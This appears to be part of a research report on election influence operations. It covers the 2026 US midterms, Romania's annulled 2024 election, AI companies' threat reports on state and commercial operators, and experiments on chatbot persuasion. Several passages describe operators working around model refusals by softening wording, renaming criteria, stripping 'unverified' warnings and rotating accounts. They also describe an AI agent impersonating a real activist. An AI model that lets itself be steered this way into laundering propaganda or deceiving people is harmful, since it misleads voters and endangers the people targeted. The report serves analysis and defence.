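Findings on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are still early. Nine days after the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported that neither AI ads nor foreign meddling appeared to have changed the results, though experts thought they might have deepened divisions and weakened trust. Most of the AI material was domestic. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups made 90%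 of the adverts. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, quotes Republican strategists saying that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

The Republican defeat is weak evidence that the adverts failed, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. It does show that running many AI adverts is not enough for a party to win a national election in a bad year. Nobody has yet published a study of the smaller foreign campaigns comparable to the study of 2016, which appeared more than six years after that election.

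### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the hardest case, because a court cancelled a national election after intelligence files alleged covert influence. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate who had campaigned almost entirely on social media, won the first round of the presidential election. GZERO Media's *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election* reports that Georgescu won 23% of the vote, four points ahead of the centrist Elena Lasconi.

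On 4 December, Romanian President Klaus Iohannis declassified five intelligence files. One described 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, according to *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been mostly dormant. A Telegram channel seems to have coordinated their posts. The files also alleged suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state, according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2024).

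Two days later the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round. The judges said one candidate, whom they did not name, had improperly received preferential treatment (Newsday, 2024). The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, pointed to the spectacular rise in popularity of a candidate who had declared no spending (Romania Insider, *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*). Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in 2025, has since said that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*).

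The files are evidence of coordinated accounts and hidden money. They don't show how many Romanian voters watched the videos or changed their vote because of them, and the published material doesn't prove who was in charge. To account for Georgescu's lead, the campaign would have had to add between two and four points to his vote, depending on whether it took votes from Lasconi or from other candidates. That is several times the effect of American campaign adverts. An effect that large is possible, because there were 13 candidates and many voters had no firm opinion of Georgescu. But many Romanians distrusted the established parties, which could explain much of his support without any fake accounts. To separate these causes, researchers would need TikTok's records of who watched the videos, linked to a survey of how those people voted.

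The harm done by the annulment is clearer. It voided 9.4 million votes, according to the nationalist party AUR, and nearly 48,000 already cast abroad in the second round. Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) says there is still no official report on what happened two years later, and quotes a political analyst describing a "collective trauma". Brussels defended the decision, while the Kremlin and the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised it. Lasconi, who lost her place in the second round, also condemned it, and said in Digi24's *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026) that she expects there will never be a report.

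AUR has published its own report of more than 400 pages on the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election, accusing the court, the intelligence services and the European Commission (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). The presidency replied that the report added nothing new to the legal debate.

On the published evidence, the annulment is hard to defend as a response to foreign influence. The government has not shown that the campaign changed the result or given voters enough information to judge for themselves. The court may still have been right that a candidate with undeclared funding had broken the rules, and letting the vote stand could have put that candidate in office.

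### Could campaigns work by spreading suspicion?

Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that its campaign had worked. Many people came to doubt that Trump's victory was legitimate, which may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. On this view, a campaign can do harm without persuading anyone, if the public stops trusting elections or the authorities overreact. The leaked Social Design Agency files suggest that some sponsors would welcome alarm about their campaigns.

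Politicians can also use foreign threats for their own purposes. In a televised address in June 2026, Trump said China had illegally acquired 220 million American voter files in what might be the largest compromise of election data in history. Matishak notes that this voter data is publicly available in all 50 states, and that the documents the White House released revealed no new weaknesses in election systems. Trump had already been calling American elections rigged for a decade, so it is hard to say how much suspicion China added.

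Domestic leaders can also calm suspicion. *After the Vote*, by the social media monitoring company Open Measures, describes thousands of accounts spreading rumours of fraud on the day of the 2026 midterms. The rumours faded after Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts that questioned the voting machines, but these didn't spread widely. In this case the president's words seem to have mattered more than the volume of posts.

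The claim that influence campaigns have indirect effects is easy to make untestable. If an unnoticed campaign counts as a success because it was stealthy, and a widely noticed one counts as a success because it caused alarm, no evidence could count against the claim. For a useful test, researchers have to specify in advance which outcome should change and by how much.

One test is a survey experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of four news stories:

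- an alarming report about a foreign campaign
- a report about the same campaign that says how few people saw it
- a report about a domestic campaign of the same size
- a story about something unrelated

They would then ask everyone whether they trust the vote count and would accept their own side's defeat. If the claim is right, the alarming report should reduce trust more than the one that gives the campaign's true reach. If the domestic campaign reduces trust just as much, foreign involvement adds little to the effect. With 5,000 people in each group, the experiment would probably detect a fall of 3 points. It would measure the effect of reading one article, not months of news coverage.

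Real announcements offer a more natural test. When a government unexpectedly reveals a campaign during a survey, researchers can compare people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after. This method would suit Iohannis's declassification of the Romanian files if a survey was under way that week, but the court ruled only two days later, so interviews would soon have reflected both events. Comparing whole elections would be a weaker test. US agencies warned the public about foreign campaigns in 2024, sometimes more than once a week, and planned no such warnings before the 2026 midterms, but the president, the type of election and the winning party also changed.

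## What AI companies have caught influence operators doing

AI companies can see influence campaigns at a much earlier stage than studies of their effects on audiences can, because operators now draft their plans, personas and work reports in chatbot conversations that the companies can read. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of such operations in 2026, and Google published shorter findings. These reports give the closest view available of how operators use AI from day to day, but they cover only operators who used an American company's product and got caught.

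Not all of these operators worked for states, and a few were taking part in their own country's politics. All nine influence cases Anthropic described involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos, so operators could do more with the best models than these cases show.

### Planning and doctrine

The most elaborate planning came from three Iranian state institutions. Anthropic banned accounts it linked to the culture ministry's Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), a provincial propaganda office in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users called their work "soft war" or "cognitive warfare". They asked Claude for paperwork that would otherwise need a staffed office: operating manuals, project portfolios, systems for managing personas, early-warning procedures and timetables for amplifying posts. The ICCO user produced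 a nine-part plan for influence abroad, in documents with the organisation's official branding. The user said the organisation's cultural attachés were "not to be the narrator, but the director", meaning other people should appear to be telling the story.

A "command room" in a Mashhad seminary ran a content factory called Manjanegh ("Catapult"). Dozens of activists rewrote the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services, and the operators paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the Bina operation attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND and Brookings.

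The operators achieved less than they planned. They wanted to work in 20 languages and had reached six. Anthropic found some of the material on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service, where channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards were showing it to Persian speakers. Anthropic doesn't mention any user asking Claude to look for weaknesses in a plan, which was the job of the specialist panel in Bittman's Czechoslovak service. A model that turns any idea into a well-organised manual could make it harder for superiors to spot a poor one.

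### Profiling an audience

The platform aimed at Malaysia was a commercial product. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that had loaded it with census figures, election data and millions of voter records. The operators used Claude to build a system that showed where race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects, could divide voters in each constituency. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse. The site rewrote real Malaysian journalism under invented bylines and republished Russian and Chinese state media stories without naming the source. The operators also used Claude to prepare dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. When Claude identified one dossier as political defamation, they negotiated milder wording and carried on.

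Anthropic did not name the customer. One request was for artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account, but this doesn't prove that he or his office ordered them. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

Levin's "inside jobs" relied on a local party to tell the foreign government what would work. Census data and a language model can partly replace that advice. But local politicians already know which subjects divide their voters, and the platform had no one trusted in any of these constituencies who could use the information.

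Profiles of individuals could do more harm even if they reach fewer people. People linked to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition movement, collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. Anyone who obtained these profiles could use them to find and punish the people listed.

### Writing and translating

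Writing is the most common use of AI in all three companies' accounts. In the Central African Republic operation, a Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group set up and funded in 2017. The operator supplied each topic along with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts that read like the work of a local journalist. The operation also offered places on a Russian state training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime on the national broadcaster.

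Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a branch of Wagner that it believes came under the SVR's control in late 2023. That description closely matches "the Company" in the leaked files, and the two are probably the same network.

Much of the operator's work was personnel management. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also drafted a scoring system for staff articles that helped decide whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. The operator also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead.

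Russian state media used Claude in a similar way. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. The stories appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated them so that they seemed independently confirmed. In one Russian state media operation, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present the claims as fact. A language model speeds up this kind of information laundering because it can remove attributions and caveats from many articles in seconds.

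Commercial and domestic operators asked AI models for content in bulk. In Kenya, one person requested batches of 50 posts, some praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person treated politics as another marketing job, using the same template to advertise shops.

Google reported in May 2026 that influence operators had used its Gemini models for research, drafting, translation and coding, but had not gained breakthrough capabilities from them. Google had not found the generated material in public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic matched some of their models' output to published posts. Google did find Operation Overload videos that used a suspected AI clone of a real journalist's voice to extend the journalist's genuine report.

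### Running accounts

OpenAI called one Chinese campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting on electricity prices, then posted them on X with links to genuine news stories. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage replies on several platforms.

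One of the work reports they uploaded set out a strategy for Facebook. Operators would give each persona a believable daily life, start with lifestyle and professional posts, and have the accounts interact with one another. They would test which topics and formats worked, combine ordinary posts with paid adverts, and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed some. This is close to the IRA's patient approach and the opposite of Secondary Infektion's single-use accounts. But the report was a plan, and most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement.

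The operators also tried to use someone else's audience, which wouldn't have required their own accounts to have followers. Posing as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers in the United States, they prepared messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer who lives in America to talk about the country's "dark side".

OpenAI banned a second Chinese cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", which attacked American trade policy with cartoons. Its users specified that the cartoons show Donald Trump and never Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood a discussion with coordinated comments.

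### Fake institutions

ChatGPT played only a small part in the International Burke Institute. The operators used it to write posts promoting the institute on five platforms and replies to real Substack users, often asking them to follow the institute's account. OpenAI found that its models had not generated the articles on the institute's website, many of which were copied. One article on migration, taken from a respected American institute, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

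The institute's own contribution was a "sovereignty index", which presented Russia favourably and criticised Western countries. One report gave the United States the top score in the world, then argued that Trump had surrendered some of the country's autonomy on a visit to Beijing. Scoring every Western country badly would have made the institute less believable.

A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles for it, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia. In a leaked document, the Social Design Agency proposed a strikingly similar institute in Haifa, run by Israeli citizens. The similarity is not evidence that the agency was responsible, and OpenAI does not name a sponsor.

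The UAE-linked network used false institutions to reach a much smaller audience. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to UAE government officials. Its operator set up a front organisation that copied a real Swiss group's identity, and used it to publish human-rights reports written by the state. The operator also used the name of a real Sudanese human rights organisation for testimony to the UN Human Rights Council, and made sure that neither of the two speeches mentioned the UAE. In addition, the operator compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts.

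Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience, but one passage describes it as delivered in a live session of the council. Diplomats there expect to hear independent witnesses, so a false identity is more useful to an operator than thousands of followers.

### Reporting to superiors

OpenAI learned most about Chinese "cyber special operations" from the status reports of the police-linked user who had asked for help against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. According to these reports, 300 operators worked on influence operations in the user's province, and other provinces had similar teams. They ran thousands of accounts and had a list of over 100 tactics, many for harassing critics of the Communist Party.

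The reports described operators faking the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. They also described operators provoking another critic, Hui Bo, into angry replies on X, filing thousands of complaints about those replies and setting up dozens of accounts that imitated his. In one report, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident to keep quiet.

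OpenAI could check some of these claims, though not the ones about offline work. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that fake obituaries of Jie were spreading, and X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, when a search for his name returned impostors. These matches make the reports more credible than the Social Design Agency's view counts, which outsiders mostly couldn't confirm.

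In the reports, one unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The YouTube videos in the campaign against Takaichi had at most four views each by late November, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Some officials were evidently told about such poor results, but the work continued. They may have cared more about intimidating dissidents than reaching a wide audience, since some critics had, according to the reports, lost followers, posted less or given up altogether.

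Hired operators had quotas as well. In a campaign that OpenAI called "Trolling Stone", someone in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help following instructions to publish 20 posts a day from each fake account and send daily progress updates. The posts defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and attacked the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage.

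### How far the material travelled

The table gives the Breakout Scale category that each company assigned to its own cases. "No Bell" is OpenAI's name for the operation that used the "Dr Manuel Godsin" byline. "Fish Food" produced the six posts on X and was linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

| Case | Who was behind it | Main route to an audience | Category |
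|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Russian state | FM radio, Telegram, local news outlets | Four |
| Russian state media desks | Russian state media staff | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT | None given |
| Iranian propaganda offices | Iranian state institutions | Channels on Iranian and foreign platforms | Three |
| UAE-linked network | UAE officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
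| "Cyber special operations" | Chinese law enforcement | Thousands of fake accounts | None given |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Probably a contractor for Chinese provincial governments | Fake accounts on X | No separate rating |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Chinese, institution unknown | Fake accounts on X | One |
| "No Bell" | Probably Russian, no sponsor named | Articles on African news sites | Low Four |
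| "Fish Food" | Probably Russian, linked to Rybar | Accounts with large followings | Top of Three |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia, no sponsor named | Website, Telegram channels | Low Three |
| French agency's network | Commercial | About 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Commercial | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| "Trolling Stone" | Partly hired, no sponsor named | Articles on Argentine news sites | Low Four |
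| Bangladesh | Domestic, supporting the Awami League, a party now out of power | Videos on three platforms | Three |
| Kenya | Domestic, pro-government | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| MEK-linked network | Exiled opposition | The movement's own media | Two |

All three operations in Category Four got their material into outlets that already had an audience. The two commercial networks had far more fake sites and accounts but stayed in Category Two. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own cases, where the widest genuine reach came through state radio and television. AI wrote material for both the successful and unsuccessful campaigns, so AI writing can't explain the difference.

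A rating of Four means that an established outlet carried the material, but it doesn't measure how many people noticed it. The largest "No Bell" Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, and OpenAI gives no readership figures for the articles. Facebook posts in "Trolling Stone" typically got fewer than ten reactions.

The companies also apply the scale unevenly. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they had spread further, which makes them Category Two by Nimmo's definitions. It gave the Russian state media desks no category, although they fed some of the largest outlets in the table. The difference between Category Two and Category Three here is therefore weak evidence, but the gap between the fake-account networks and the radio station is wide enough to trust.

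### From single prompts to standing instructions

The simplest way to use a chatbot is to ask for a text, copy it and ask again. In "Fish Food", for example, one prompt produced a batch of seven tweets. Operators in several of Anthropic's cases used a standing instruction file, which the software gives the model at the start of every session so they don't have to explain the mission again.

The UAE operator used a file to set up an AI persona called "Deadshot" with the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The same mission appeared in hundreds of sessions. The MEK-linked network shared an agent called "Viktor", with separate memory files for each workspace. The files listed banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, and one member added the MEK's founding doctrine for others to reuse. With files like these, people who had never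 met could produce matching propaganda, and the agent could keep working without someone directing each session.

"Viktor" also impersonated a real activist. Operators had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, told it that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that AI was involved. The conversations relied on trust the activist had earned.

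The most automated production was in Bangladesh. One person in a rural district wrote a program that prompted Claude to generate 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The results went into cloud folders and were turned into audio and video, and another script scheduled the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced about 100 batches, with at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in total. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League directed or paid for the work.

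People still made most of the important decisions. The operator in Bangui chose the topics, and the Kenyan operator settled the message before opening Claude. A committee approved the MEK-linked network's output, and a manager sent the "No Bell" user corrections in Russian. On Schroeder and colleagues' four-level ladder, these cases mostly belong on the first two levels. The Bangladeshi pipeline needed little supervision, but it followed a fixed schedule. None of the companies describes a model that changed a campaign's message by itself in response to public reaction.

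Hackers have gone further. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. The agents could tell after each attempt whether it had worked. An influence operator can tell just as clearly whether its accounts have been removed, but not whether it has changed anyone's mind.

Google's findings are similar. As of September, the company had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic's account of the impersonated activist is close to a counterexample, though Anthropic doesn't know whether the conversations persuaded anyone. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers of all kinds moving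 from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents.

### Secrecy in both directions

Operators tried to hide from AI companies and from their own audiences. Chinese, Russian and Iranian users reached blocked services through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and some Iranian users registered with foreign phone numbers. Users asked for text that sounded human or contained no trace of Russian. Ynetnews' *Google* reports that Iranian operators also took more care over portraits, using language models to write instructions for image generators that specified even the lighting and skin texture.

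Some of these precautions failed on details. The "No Bell" operator sometimes asked for text without long dashes, which many readers associate with AI. A Ghanaian site published one of the articles with the dashes cut out and the sentences garbled. An article on the Burke Institute's site called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

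The operators revealed much more in their conversations. The Iranian users concealed where they were connecting from but repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs. The UAE operator's instruction file listed the senior officials who were to receive the work. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The "No Bell" user explained that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to annoy Trump's team.

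Some of this was carelessness, but some was necessary for the work. To get a useful status report from a model, an operator has to describe what happened, and to get a contract, they have to say who employs whom. An operator who asks only for tweets reveals little, but one who hands over planning, staffing and reporting gives the company something close to the leaked contractor files. Standing instruction files expose the operator further, because they put the aims, sources and rules in one place.

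### What the companies cannot see

Each company sees only its own users, and often only part of their work. The Bangladeshi operator probably took the image descriptions to another company's model, and the "No Bell" user worked with both ChatGPT and Gemini. Once a text leaves Claude, Anthropic can trace it only by searching for it in public. Outside tips started several investigations. Researchers who track Wagner alerted Anthropic to the operator in Bangui, Meta gave OpenAI the lead on "No Bell", and OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan operator, who had already been active on OpenAI's platform.

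The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have their own interests. Anthropic says that it selected its most notable and novel cases, so nobody can use them to estimate how common each method is. OpenAI's account of the Chinese campaigns concerns criticism of the data centres its business needs and false claims about its product. The evidence of fake accounts is convincing, and OpenAI calls the debate about data centres legitimate. Still, OpenAI has a reason to publicise foreign involvement in criticism of its industry, even when the foreign posts reached almost nobody.

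AI companies' largest blind spot is open-weight models that operators run privately. Besides DeepSeek and Qwen, the Chinese status reports mention experiments with the image-recognition model YOLOv8, and they describe using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. In the Takaichi campaign, OpenAI found cartoons and posts that matched the user's description, and the site hosting some of the cartoons listed them as AI-generated, but they didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to Chinese law enforcement only because the user had brought the paperwork to ChatGPT.

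The published cases may therefore overrepresent careless operators, small contractors and people without the skill or hardware to run their own models. A well-organised intelligence service could be doing the same work in private. But the evidence doesn't show that all capable operators have stopped using AI companies' services. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team worked for government clients, had Chinese models available and still used ChatGPT to criticise American AI. OpenAI couldn't determine why. One plausible reason is that ChatGPT writes better English, an advantage that would shrink as open-weight models improve.

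Interviews offer a partial check, because people can describe their work whichever model they use. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as Indian influencers, political consultants and advertisers who made the material. They found the same kind of gains as the AI companies did, with AI helping people work across languages and formats and evade human and automated detection. The Taiwanese interviewees thought outright deception was only part of the problem, and worried more about campaigns that make a view look more common than it is. The Kenyan posts and the Chinese comment batches fit that description.

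Unlike the operators in the companies' reports, many of the Indian creators made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. They wanted to persuade people more than to fool them. Threat investigators look for concealment, so their reports will mostly miss this kind of propaganda. A state could also use it by paying local creators who openly use AI and hiding only the payment.

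## Experiments on how well AI persuades people

AI companies can see operators asking for propaganda, but they rarely learn whether it persuaded anyone. Researchers can test this by choosing at random who reads a text or talks to a chatbot, then comparing people's opinions afterwards. Their experiments show that current models persuade well once they have someone's attention, often better than skilled people. Most experiments pay participants, so they don't test whether models can get that attention.

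### Propaganda articles

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) reports that 43.5% of people who read the articles agreed with their main claims, compared with 24.4% of a control group. Even this early model therefore raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, at least immediately after people read its articles.

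*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real campaign that used DC Weekly, a fake American news site with invented journalists and ties to Russia. The site helped launder more than a dozen false stories, and members of Congress repeated one of them, that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The researchers collected nearly everything the site had published before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

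Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and replaced the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. After that the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles that other outlets had published the same day. One article contained a leftover note that named GPT-3 as its author. Other notes included instructions to favour Republicans or be cynical about NATO. Some notes contained scores out of 100 for an article's importance, so the operators probably used the model to choose stories as well as rewrite them.

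The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues mainly used the busier months before that for comparison, to avoid exaggerating the gain. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing.

The range of topics also widened. The operators could now take stories from mainstream outlets and Russian-language state media, because the model translated them and added the slant. Articles about guns and crime became much more common, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The main measure of range is weaker evidence. The researchers used software to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that mixture, which is zero for an article on a single topic and higher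 for a more even mixture. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles became more mixed, but a site could cover all 28 topics with an entropy of zero if each article stuck to one.

The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before it switched to AI and ten it published afterwards. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The AI articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible.

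The operators had stolen the earlier articles from established partisan outlets, so the model's rewrites were about as persuasive as the work of people who write propaganda or partisan news for a living. The study doesn't measure how many people visited the site. Most of the site's articles were probably there to make it look like a real newspaper when it published a planted story, so having plenty of passable articles mattered more than having brilliant ones.

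### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot can answer objections, which an article can't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

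The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved ratings by 11.8 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade most, and had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

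A state could do the same in private, but the researchers trained the second model on 56,283 conversations for which they had measured the change in opinion. A contractor that counts only posts and views would have to pay for surveys to get such data. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran much of this research, doesn't share transcripts from its later experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

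Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before three national elections, in a *Nature* study described in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. About a third of the US effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

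The effect was probably smaller in the United States because almost everyone there already had an opinion of Trump. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. This suggests that a state would influence voters more in a referendum or an election with a little-known candidate than in an American presidential race. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them.

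### Why persuasive models are less accurate

The settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, raters judged 81% of the models' claims to be accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. In those settings the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of which were inaccurate.

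David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If so, the false claims are a by-product of asking for more facts. In a test that supports this view, the researchers told a large open-weight model to use fabricated information. The share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model was no more persuasive.

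People's own judgement seems to offer little protection against false claims. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

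An operator therefore gains little by telling a model to lie, and could instead persuade people with selected truths that fact-checkers can't refute. Some campaigns can't do this because they aim to spread a particular falsehood, such as the claim that the US army made the AIDS virus. Hackenburg and colleagues cite separate experiments in which models convinced people of conspiracy theories.

### Tailoring messages to the person

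The evidence mostly suggests that using personal data to tailor arguments to each individual makes a model only slightly more persuasive. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of tailoring, using information such as age, party, ideology and the person's own explanation of their views. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point.

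Earlier and smaller studies also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviews three trials that compared targeted and untargeted messages and found no significant difference in attitudes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The finding on interactive messages conflicts with the much larger British experiments, which are more reliable on this point because they could detect smaller differences.

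Some evidence does suggest that targeting makes messages more persuasive. People rate messages that match their personality as more persuasive, but such ratings are a poor guide to whether a message changes minds. An experiment by Tappin and colleagues is more useful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report that both targeted and untargeted messages in that experiment moved opinion on one policy, but only targeted messages clearly moved it on another policy, which concerned immigration.

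These studies test what to say to someone who is already listening. Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to approach and which topics to raise, as on the Malaysian platform, but none of them tests that.

### Models against expert persuaders

Most campaigns already employ people who can argue, so the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with human persuaders, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people who weren't told which they were talking to. The models moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 points more than professional charity canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters who had spent about eight hours preparing. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a model raised the average donation by about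 21p, while the canvassers raised it by about 7p.

The models' advantage came from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had been coached on the AI's methods.

This limit matters for personas, because an account that answers every comment within a second with 300 words of evidence will look automated. People found the slower models noticeably more human. So an operator has to give up the models' advantage over experts to keep the persona believable. But a persona that argues as well as a coached champion debater still argues far better than the hired commentators in the leaked files, and one operator could run many of them at once.

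The effects faded within months. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. A campaign would have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them, and no one yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

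### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

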